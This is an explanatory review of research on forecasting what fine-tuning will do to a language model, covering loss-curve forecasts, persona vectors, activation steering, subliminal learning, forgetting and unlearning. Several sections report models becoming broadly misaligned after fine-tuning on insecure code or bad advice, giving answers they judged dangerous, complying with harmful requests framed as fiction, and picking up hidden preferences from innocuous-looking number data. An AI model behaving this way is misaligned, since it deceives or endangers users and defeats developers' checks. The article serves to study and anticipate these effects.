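When the useful information is numerical, a better formula can do as well as a language model. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first fifth of a training run and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. Adding the complete curves of the three most similar past runs cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39% on curves of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. The error fell by only about 10% when there were just 17 past runs to choose from, because the benefit depended on having a close match. A small network built for extrapolating curves did as well as Sol when given the same three runs, with a skill score of 0.82 against Sol's 0.80, on a scale where 0 means repeating the last observed value and 1 is a perfect forecast.

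More records can also make forecasts worse. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 9 billion weights on public training runs, and it learned to forecast loss curves as well as the best frontier model. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, which are much noisier, it did worse than repeating the last value. Its skill score on reward curves fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as the collection grew from 918 runs to 8,727, and most of the added runs were of other kinds.

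All of these forecasts concern the quantity that training was meant to improve. The closest evidence on side effects is from Chen and colleagues, who found that prompted models improved when shown the results of weaker models. Those results came from the new dataset, not from old ones.

### A formula with a short trial run

Experts in Dawes's studies usually knew whether a cue should raise or lower a forecast, but people forecasting how language models will behave can need past results to learn even that. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a model with a billion weights and tried to predict which of any two would do better after fine-tuning. Perplexity, the obvious cue, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Picking the version with the lower perplexity was right only 33 to 38%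 of the time, so picking the one with the higher perplexity would have worked better. A classifier that learned from past comparisons how to use perplexity and four other measures was right about 75% of the time.

The most accurate formula of this kind predicts a fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives it 24 inputs. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, how many rows are near-duplicates, and how surprising the text is to a language model. The other ten come from a 100-step fine-tuning run, which takes about eight minutes, and include how quickly and steadily the loss falls. A set of small decision trees turns the inputs into a predicted score.

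They fitted and tested the formula on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 370 runs held out for testing, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the forecasts were within 3 points. This precision is impressive, even though the outcomes varied so widely that crude methods could also tell many good runs from bad ones. More than half of the fine-tuned models scored below 50%.

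| Inputs | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| Trial run only | 3.38 |
| Both | 1.47 |

The trial run matters because the same data can suit one model or learning rate but not another, and the first 100 steps give some sign of whether it does. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' formula for side effects has only one input that differs between models trained on the same dataset, and that input is weak.

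A formula fitted to one model's runs doesn't apply to all models. Luo and colleagues collected new runs and refitted the formula for each of two other models. The typical error was 5.02 points with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 3.75 points with 450 runs of Qwen2-0.5B. A company that fine-tunes the same model every day could collect that many runs, but one that switches models every few months probably could not.

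Luo and colleagues warn against using the formula as a safety filter. None of its inputs measures whether the responses flatter, deceive or endanger anyone. Most of the dataset features would be almost identical for Betley and colleagues' insecure code dataset and for the control dataset, in which the user asked for insecure code, yet only the first made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

A developer could instead test the model for bad behaviour after the 100 steps, which might catch side effects that appear early. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models had often learned most of the coding task before they showed any significant misalignment, so a short trial could easily miss it.

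It is also not always easy to separate intended performance from side effects. If a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails and its MMLU score collapses, the drop is a side effect that a formula like this one could forecast.

### Examples in the prompt as a stand-in for training

A developer can run a trial that takes even less compute by pasting some rows of the dataset into the prompt and asking the model about other things. The examples influence the model's answers in that conversation without changing its weights. If the model then behaved as it would after fine-tuning, a forecaster would hardly need past results.

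Betley and colleagues put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt and saw no emergent misalignment. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) later saw it with other data. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, they gave each of 11 models 16 examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice and then asked about unrelated subjects. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, and 24% of the time when the examples were 16 common misconceptions instead. Most of the other models were much less affected, and one gave no misaligned answers in either test.

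Putting training examples in the prompt can therefore reveal some side effects, but it would have missed the best-known one, the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. When Afonin and colleagues put 64 examples of insecure code in the prompt, none of the four models they tried gave a misaligned answer. They suspect that the code looked too different from the questions. One model responded to a request for help with a hangover by writing the start of a web program.

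Even where prompting with examples and fine-tuning give the same result, the cause may differ. The models often wrote in their reasoning that an answer was dangerous, then gave it anyway to keep up the pattern in the examples. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to put safety first cut its misaligned answers from 24% to about 1%. A fine-tuned model has no examples in its prompt to imitate. Afonin and colleagues did not fine-tune the same models on the same data, so their rates don't measure how closely the effect of the prompt matches that of training.

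Tianyi Qiu, who ran a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, tried to improve the stand-in by training it on records of real fine-tuning. Like Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Inkling, the forecaster learns from side effects, not from intended performance. First, the team fine-tunes a copy of a model on one dataset, such as slightly harmful career advice, and records its answers to questions from another area, such as finance. Then they show the original model some of the career advice and the finance questions, and train it to give the fine-tuned copy's answers. When asked how much to invest, for example, the original model might refuse to give unethical advice, while the fine-tuned copy might recommend putting everything into the stock market. After enough examples, the original model should learn to answer as if it had been fine-tuned on the data it is shown.

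The experiment split 100 areas of advice into two halves. The team paired training data from each of the first 50 areas with questions from each of the same 50, which gave 2,500 combinations for training the forecaster. They tested it on combinations in which the data, the questions or both came from the other 50 areas. Another language model rated each answer for evil from 0 to 100, and the forecaster's error was the difference between the ratings of its answers and those of the real fine-tuned copy.

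The hardest baselines to beat used the answers of real fine-tuned copies, shuffled so that they no longer matched their datasets. Like a base rate, these baselines show how models tend to answer after this sort of training, but not what a particular dataset does. A forecaster built on a model with 4 billion weights beat them on all three kinds of new combination, but one built on a model with 0.5 billion weights did not. The smaller model's answers depended almost entirely on the question rather than the dataset, so there was little for a forecaster to learn.

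Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, making it more typical of models in general. Qiu's method can avoid this problem if the developer uses the trained copy only as a forecaster and does the real fine-tuning on the original model.

The method also produces whole answers, so a person reading them could notice a strange habit that nobody had thought to list. This is an advantage over the yes-or-no questions in AlignmentForecastBench, where models forecasting their own side effects did no better than chance.

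It is not yet clear whether the forecaster can predict anything surprising. Once someone has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment, it is easy to guess that a model trained on bad career advice will also give bad financial advice, and the team did not compare the forecaster with people. A second experiment, on preferences, also went well, but the links were again easy to guess. For example, a model trained to want to be an artist was more likely to deal with stress through creative activities. The team then looked for harder cases, including nine surprising results from earlier research, but could not reproduce the surprises in models of up to 14 billion weights, so it had nothing surprising to forecast. Ye and colleagues' collection could provide harder cases, since it contains thousands of datasets built to have unexpected effects on a model with only 1.7 billion weights.

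## Forecasting from a model's internals

A developer who has a model's weights can measure how the model represents the training data internally, in addition to putting training examples in its prompt. The developer might then find effects that no one would notice by reading the text.

### Activations and directions

At each layer of a model, every token has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. Texts that share a property, such as a rude tone, tend to shift these numbers in a similar way, and researchers call that shared shift a direction.

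The usual way to find a direction is to average the activations for texts that have the property, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. In a model with only two activations, for example, rude answers might average (2, 5) and polite ones (2, 1). The difference is (0, 4), so the rudeness direction depends only on the second activation. Projecting a new text onto a direction means measuring how far the text's activations lie along that direction, which here means reading off the second number.

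Researchers can also add a direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. This tests whether the direction affects behaviour or is only correlated with it. If adding the rudeness direction makes the answers ruder, the direction has an effect.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (not the team behind AlignmentForecastBench), applies this to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To find a trait's direction, the researchers instruct a model to show the trait while answering questions, then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first.

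To forecast the effect of a dataset, they compare each response $y_i$ in the data with the response $y_i'$ that the model would have written to the same prompt $x_i$ before training:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,y_i')\bigr)\cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over the response and $v$ is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. If the responses in the training data average 3.0 on the rudeness direction and the model's own responses average 2.5, $\Delta P$ is 0.5. The model's own responses are the baseline because rude training data will change a polite model more than one that is already rude.

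The researchers found that datasets with a larger $\Delta P$ led to stronger traits after fine-tuning, but $\Delta P$ is not a probability or a percentage. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study from the MATS research programme, warns that a direction can have a large generic component that many datasets would match, so a positive projection doesn't guarantee that the trait will increase. To interpret $\Delta P$, a developer has to fine-tune the same model on other datasets and see how the trait changed at each value. Fitting a formula to past runs requires the same kind of fine-tuning.

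A direction may also fail to measure the trait it is named after. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reuses seven of these trait directions and finds that the sycophancy direction barely distinguishes advice built around pushback from advice with none (AUROC 0.57).

The MATS study needed no past runs because it ranked many traits for a single dataset. The researchers tried to predict which of 265 values, such as "luxury" or "trauma responsiveness", a model would express more after training. They compared forecasts from activations, from gradients, and from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning. All three kinds of forecast mostly correlated positively with the real changes, but the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. Much of the success may come from predicting only whether the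 model will refuse more or fewer requests.

Activations gave the most consistent forecasts overall, but embeddings, which don't require access to the model's weights, did better for supervised fine-tuning. An exception was training on buggy code, which made a model express some safety-related values less. The embeddings failed to predict this, while the forecast from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes.

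### Adding the average of the data

The method in *From Data to Behavior* needs neither trait directions nor past runs. Wang and colleagues average the activations $h_i^{(l)}$ at the last token of all $n$ training examples, in every layer $l$, and add a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activations $a^{(l)}$ on the test questions:

$$h_f^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h_f^{(l)}$$

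The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The forecast is how often the altered model shows the behaviour. The method can only forecast behaviours that the developer already knows to test for.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used four datasets, each designed to make a model favour a particular subject, such as pandas. People and language models had filtered out examples that seemed related to the subject. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the subject when it was asked for a favourite animal, place or leader.

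| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise of about 13 percentage points, but the actual rise was 89. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. The average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change. The method ranked the four changes correctly, from Reagan to New York, but by narrow margins. The predicted rises for Reagan and pandas differ by 0.2 points, and those for the UK and New York by 0.4.

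Fine-tuning on a comparison dataset with no planted preference also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%. Most of the fall was therefore not caused by a hidden preference for New York, and the average activations did not show what caused it.

Wang and colleagues describe their choice of the scaling factor $\alpha$ in two ways. In the main text, they write that they took "the best result" for $\alpha$ between 0 and 8. If "best" meant closest to the real outcome, the forecasts would have depended on the outcomes they were supposed to predict. In an appendix, they write instead that they used the largest $\alpha$ at which the model still wrote coherently and showed the behaviour most strongly.

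Wang and colleagues' safety tests support the appendix. In one, fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gave a forecast of 46.9%, and setting it to 2 gave 52.1%. (Setting it to 3 gave only 1.1%, because a strong push makes the model write nonsense.) They reported the 52.1% forecast, although 46.9% was much closer to the actual rate. So the outcome doesn't seem to have influenced their choice of $\alpha$, at least in this case.

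The appendix's rule has a different drawback. It picks the $\alpha$ that brings out a behaviour most strongly, and because an $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, it almost never forecasts a decrease. It therefore had little chance of predicting the fall for New York. It also tends to exaggerate small rises. Across the four safety datasets, two of harmless instructions and two of code, its average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for assuming no change.

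False alarms are hard to judge from the published figures. Wang and colleagues entered a forecast as 0 when it differed from the starting rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. The forecasts for the comparison dataset all appear as 0, but they may still have differed from the starting rate by less than the threshold.

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for hidden signals in the data. Their prompt explained that data can carry hidden preferences, named Reagan as the suspected subject and listed possible signs, such as a folksy storytelling style. GPT-4o still failed to detect the bias. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was already old when the paper came out in February 2026. Ye and colleagues later found that GPT-5.6 Sol could often name the side effect of data in which researchers saw very little, so a current model might do better on this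 data too.

The method is cheap. In four timed comparisons on two models, it took between 10 and 27% of the graphics-processor time that fine-tuning took.

### Concepts in preference data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It makes the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to predict what a model would learn from about 260,000 such pairs in Dolci, a public dataset.

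They use a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used to find its "toxic persona" feature. For each pair of responses, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. They average these scores over clusters of related features and groups of similar pairs. They then subtract the average for the rest of the dataset, because chosen responses may activate more features just by being longer. For example, a high result for refusals in a group of medical questions would predict that the model will refuse such questions more often.

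They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and measured how its features changed. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). Forecasts about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the model had few examples to learn from.

For the 90% figure, Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, using the same autoencoder that had produced the forecasts. They were therefore predicting that the model would answer these prompts more like the chosen responses, which is what DPO is meant to achieve. Predicting that fine-tuning on insecure code will make a model praise Hitler is much harder.

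The method is still useful, because nobody can read 260,000 pairs and work out what a model will learn from them. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes several surprising effects. Some chosen responses complied with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and training on the data made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The trained model also supplied more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. Its overall sycophancy hardly changed, but it began to flatter people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. One group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the trained model responded enthusiastically to such requests.

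This method partly solves a problem with yes-or-no benchmarks, because it found the fish, which no developer would have put on a list of failure modes. It still relies on judgment. The autoencoder finds where chosen and rejected responses differ, but GPT-5-mini described what the clusters had in common, and the researchers browsed the examples themselves.

Goodfire, which sells a product based on this work, argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what training will teach, while its own approach measures this directly. But it doesn't compare the two. Its approach also measures a property of the data, which isn't always what the model learns. In the MATS study, the chosen responses in one preference dataset were safer than the rejected ones, which suggested that training would make the model safer. Training made the model less safe, because even the chosen responses were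 much less safe than the model's own. The persona vector method, which compares the data with the model's own responses, could in principle have caught this.

### Which questions will bring out the misalignment

A fine-tuned model with emergent misalignment may answer one question normally and give a misaligned answer to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

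They ran two sets of test questions, 320 about harmful subjects and 1,414 typical of ordinary users, through Qwen models with 32 billion weights. They measured the activations for each question along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer will be. The regression explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores on questions left out of the fitting.

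This shows that the model's earlier state partly determines where the misalignment appears. But the regression learns from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer must fine-tune and test the model before using the regression. None of its inputs come from the fine-tuning data. It could help a developer choose further questions to test, but it can't predict whether a new dataset is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also tested only three pairings of a model and a dataset here, all with models from one family.

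### Side effects of steering

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but it can also have side effects, so researchers can use it to test, with little compute, whether the model's internals can predict them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored the effect on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant.

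The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects of steering. One reason is that the effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between the two directions is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both results.

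Ong and colleagues therefore used the model's ordinary, unsteered text to estimate how a change in one layer carries through to a later layer. They also trained a probe for each behaviour, which is a weighted sum of activations that detects it. If $v_i$ is the steering direction, $W$ the estimated effect of the layers in between, and $r_j$ the probe for behaviour $j$, the forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

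For the 10% of side effects that the formula predicted would be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was correct 50 to 58% of the time.

The formula was less useful for predicting the size of side effects. A behaviour's average response to other steering directions better predicted which would be largest. AlignmentForecastBench reported a similar result for fine-tuning, where the past frequencies of failure modes were about as useful as reading the data for deciding which ones to test. Ong and colleagues made their forecasts without any steered text, but their success may not carry over to fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout a model.

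Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, also found that measurements taken before steering with individual autoencoder features help predict its side effects.

### Signals that no reader can see

Internals should offer the greatest advantage when fine-tuning data changes a model through patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the original model, on the rest. The student started naming owls as its favourite animal.

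This works only if the teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a fondness for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, explain this by accidental connections in the weights. The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes how likely it is to generate certain numbers, even though those numbers are unrelated in meaning to owls. The student has the same accidental connections, so training it on the teacher's numbers also increases its preference for owls. To test this explanation, they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened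 the effect if it depended on the numbers' meaning, as it might if nine were linked to cats through their nine lives.

In subliminal learning, only a few numbers in the training data may carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens, and that excluding these positions from training mostly removes it.

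Cloud and colleagues asked language models to judge the number lists and also put examples in a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the teacher's preferred animal. Measuring a model's internals was only partly successful. Hadley and Gultepe ran the lists through a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on them and found no trace of the animal in its activations. Its gradients pointed towards the right animal, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama, but only when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by steering. When they had created it with an instruction, as Cloud and colleagues mainly did, the gradients did not reveal the animal.

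Even in the successful cases, the researchers relied on a list of candidate animals whose directions they already knew. They say they probably would not have identified the hidden preference without the list.

These results are hard to reconcile with *From Data to Behavior*, which used instructed teachers and presents average activations as a way to predict subliminal learning. The data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for signs such as an optimistic American tone, which suggests that the Reagan dataset was ordinary prose. Average activations could reflect such a tone but not a preference hidden in numbers. This would also explain why as few as four examples were enough to forecast a rise, from 9.4% to 15.6%. If so, a good enough reader might also notice the tone.

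Some forecasts of subliminal learning use the teacher model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* finds that a student is unlikely to pick up a preference from the teacher if adding the teacher's direction to the original model doesn't produce that preference. But a developer who gets a dataset from someone else usually won't have the teacher.

The strength of a teacher's preference can be a poor guide to the strength of its student's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports on 102 teachers trained to prefer dogs. Sixty of them gave "dog" a probability above 0.99 on the test questions, but their students' probabilities ranged from 0.036 to 0.968.

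### Closed models and the missing comparison

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an online service can't measure its internals, but could measure those of an open model. This might work for side effects that follow from the meaning of the text, since most of the ones Ye and colleagues studied also appeared in other models. It would fail for subliminal learning, which requires the same starting model.

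Chen and colleagues used how often each model gave the bad answer before fine-tuning as the nearest substitute for Wang and colleagues' method on AlignmentForecastBench. This rate had an AUROC of only 0.410. It doesn't use the model's activations or the training data, so the low score is not evidence against forecasts based on a model's internals.

No published study seems to have compared internals-based forecasts with a current frontier model's predictions for the same fine-tuning runs. The baselines so far have been weak. *From Data to Behavior* used GPT-4o, and the MATS study used text embeddings. Ong and colleagues compared their steering forecasts with the similarity between written descriptions of the behaviours, but not with a language model's predictions.

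The missing test would be fairly easy to run on Ye and colleagues' datasets. The model they fine-tuned, Qwen3-1.7B, is open, and three GPT-5.6 models have already made a forecast for every dataset in the original collection.

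## Forecasting what a model will forget or unlearn

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose knowledge or skills that the developer wanted to keep. In one respect these losses are easier to forecast than new behaviours such as ChatGPT's goblins, because the developer can list what the model gets right before training instead of having to imagine what might appear. But the list may contain thousands of items, and the model will usually lose only a few of them.

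### Which old answers a correction will break

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, turned forgetting into a forecasting task. They fine-tuned a model for about 30 steps on the right answer to a single question it had gotten wrong. They then tested it on 3,600 examples from its earlier training to see which of its correct answers had become wrong, usually 1 to 10% of them. The forecaster has to pick out those examples without running the fine-tuned model on all 3,600.

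What a model forgets can look arbitrary. After FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, was corrected on a question about research methods, it no longer recognised "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this by reading the questions.

The correction changed the model's logits, which are its raw scores for each possible next word. On the research question, it lowered the score of "duplicates" by 3.78 and that of "not" (the start of "not duplicates") by 3.38. This didn't affect the answer there, because neither word was likely. But about a tenth of each change carried over to the question about losing weight, where "duplicates" had been narrowly ahead of "not", at −2.23 against −2.30. "Duplicates" fell to −2.63 and "not" to −2.56, which put "not" ahead.

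Jin and Ren compared several forecasters. A frequency baseline ignores the new correction and flags any old example that past corrections often broke. A logit forecaster estimates how much of the change in scores will carry over, so the developer has to make the correction first. A representation forecaster needs only the two texts. It uses a language model trained on past corrections to turn the correction $i$ and the old example $j$ into lists of numbers, $h_i$ and $h_j$, and computes

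$$p = \sigma(h_i \cdot h_j + b_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $b_j$ is the log odds that a past correction broke example $j$. If 10 of 100 past corrections broke it, $b_j$ is $\ln(10/90)$, or −2.2, which on its own gives a forecast of 10%. If the product of the two lists is 1.5, the forecast rises to 33%.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged examples that really broke) with recall $R$ (the share of broken examples that the forecaster flagged):

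$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, flagging every example when 5% of them break scores only 9.5.

| Model and weights trained | Frequency baseline | Logit forecaster | Representation forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 (0.4 billion), all weights | 55.8 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (0.8 billion), all weights | 48.4 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 (0.8 billion), LoRA | 43.9 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
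| FLAN-T5 (3 billion), LoRA | 41.4 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

The representation forecaster did best every time, but on FLAN-T5 it beat the frequency baseline by less than five points. Some old answers are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next, and knowing which ones helps a lot in forecasting, much like knowing the base rates in AlignmentForecastBench. This was even clearer when the corrections came from unfamiliar tasks, where the baseline scored 46.2 and the representation forecaster scored 50.1, but only 34.9 without its frequency term.

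Even imperfect forecasts improved replay, a common way to limit forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training. After a series of corrections without replay, BART0 lost 9.3% of its earlier correct answers. Replaying random examples cut the loss to 5.8%, replaying those the frequency baseline flagged cut it to 4.6%, and replaying those the representation forecaster flagged cut it to 1.6%.

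### Filling in a table

The follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), treats forgetting as a table with missing entries. Each row is a new task, each column is an old document, and each cell records how much worse the model predicts that document after learning that task.

In this invented example, a developer has complete results for two past tasks and has checked only two documents after training on a third.

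| New task | News story | Program code | Recipe | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Paraphrasing | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Translating | 5 | 4 | ? | ? |

Suppose the translating row is $a$ times the summarising row plus $b$ times the paraphrasing row. The known cells give $4a + 2b = 5$ and $a + 6b = 4$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The forecast is then $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$ for the recipe and $6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 7$ for the poem. Using only the average past damage to each document would have given forecasts of 3 and 4.

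Real tables are noisy, so Jin and Ren look for a small number $r$ of underlying patterns that best reproduce all the known cells:

$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}$$

Here $\alpha_{ik}$ is how strongly task $i$ brings out pattern $k$, and $\beta_{jk}$ is how much that pattern damages document $j$. If there were only one pattern, every task would do the most damage to the same documents. For OLMo-7B, an open model, the table had 85 tasks and about 142,000 documents. One pattern explained more than half of the variation on the OLMo models, and three explained at least 69%. Three patterns explained over 88% on the older MPT and Pythia models but about 65% on the newer OLMo2, so forgetting may be getting harder to summarise with a few patterns as models improve.

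The textual similarity between a new task and an old document had a correlation of less than 0.1 with forgetting, so comparing the texts would not have revealed these patterns. Comparing their gradients worked no better.

To fill in a new row, Jin and Ren measure forgetting on 30 examples, either after the full fine-tuning run or after its first 10%, and predict the rest. On familiar kinds of task, the method achieved an F1 score of 58.2 at predicting which answers an OLMo model would lose, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler formula, which adds one number for the task to one for the example, scored 55.8. On unfamiliar tasks, the simpler formula was slightly ahead, by 43.6 to 42.9.

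### Newer models

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested newer open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In most experiments, they taught a model some invented facts, then trained it on others and tracked 64 from the first set. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero.

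Researchers nudged the weights slightly and measured how the margins responded. These measurements predicted the effects of other small nudges, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But all five forgetting forecasts that the researchers based on the measurements and registered in advance failed. In the smallest model, losing a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had checked.

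They had more success with an upper limit on the chance that the model will forget a given fact:

$$U = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\bigl(V + c(a-R)/3\bigr)}\right)$$

$a$ is roughly the lowest margin that the fact reaches in a trial run, and $R$ measures how much the fact's response to nudges changes during that run. $V$ allows for the randomness that builds up during training, and $c$ is the most that one step can add. With invented values of $a = 1$, $R = 0.4$, $V = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$, the limit is 0.25%. If $R$ is 0.9 instead, the limit rises to 79%, which is almost useless to the developer.

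In 34,256 checks across 112 combinations of model, data and settings, models never forgot a fact for which this limit was below 5%. But only 24% of the facts met that threshold, and models still remembered most of the facts that missed it because $R$ was too large. Leaving out $R$ raised the share to 81%, but the limit then failed in 14 of the 112 combinations. The measurements typically take as much computation as 38 training runs, so the method makes sense only for someone who will repeat the same training many times, such as a company adapting one model for many customers.

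A simpler signal is how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have drifted from the original's. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this signal on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. More drift correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another, and each comparison had only six data points.

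*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) addresses the opposite problem of forecasting which texts a model will memorise. Its classifier learns from one past fine-tuning run and then uses only measurements of the original model, so it needs no trial run on the new data.

### Why unlearning damages nearby knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, which might include knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, while keeping the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a common method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). When the model processes text that it should forget, RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards a random direction, so later layers receive something close to noise. When the model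 processes ordinary text, RMU keeps that layer's activations near their original values.

Hazardous and ordinary biology are hard to separate because they share many concepts. A model probably represents how a virus enters a cell similarly whether the text is a textbook or a weapons manual, so scrambling that representation for one can scramble it for the other. Chemistry and medicine share some of these concepts too.

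In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyzed how unlearning affects retained examples in a simple case, linear regression. If the developer unlearns one example $x_f$ by running training in reverse, the extra error on a retained example $x_q$ is roughly proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$, the square of their overlap. An overlap of 0.8 therefore causes about 16 times as much extra error as an overlap of 0.2. They also found that damage in image classifiers was concentrated on examples similar to the unlearned ones. Their analysis of a related method suggests that further training on retained examples can reduce the error on those examples without reducing it on similar ones that the developer left out.

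Wybitul and colleagues tested whether shared representations cause the damage in language models. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, making some of them store biology more separately from everything else, and then made each model unlearn biology. For the same loss of biology, the models with the most separate biology had about a quarter as much damage elsewhere under RMU and one other method, and about three quarters as much under a third method. Closely related subjects, including chemistry and medicine, were damaged more than the rest. The training used to separate biology may have changed the models in other ways. Measured separation also didn't perfectly predict the damage, because one of the less separated models did about as well under RMU as the most separated ones.

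A developer can easily miss this kind of damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), unlearning barely changed scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbots, but made answers to questions designed to find gaps significantly worse.

### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tried to predict the damage from text alone. (This is a different Su.) They built 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages on ten topics and unlearned each set separately from two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three methods, but not RMU. To measure the damage to some other set of passages $e$, they compared its rise in perplexity with that of the removed set $f$:

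$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity of } e \text{ after}/\text{before})}{\ln(\text{perplexity of } f \text{ after}/\text{before})}$$

With the harshest method on Llama, perplexity rose on average by a factor of 5.20 on the removed passages, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on passages about other topics. That makes $\rho$ about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics, where 0 would mean no collateral damage. The effect on behaviour was smaller. In a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the removed passages, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics.

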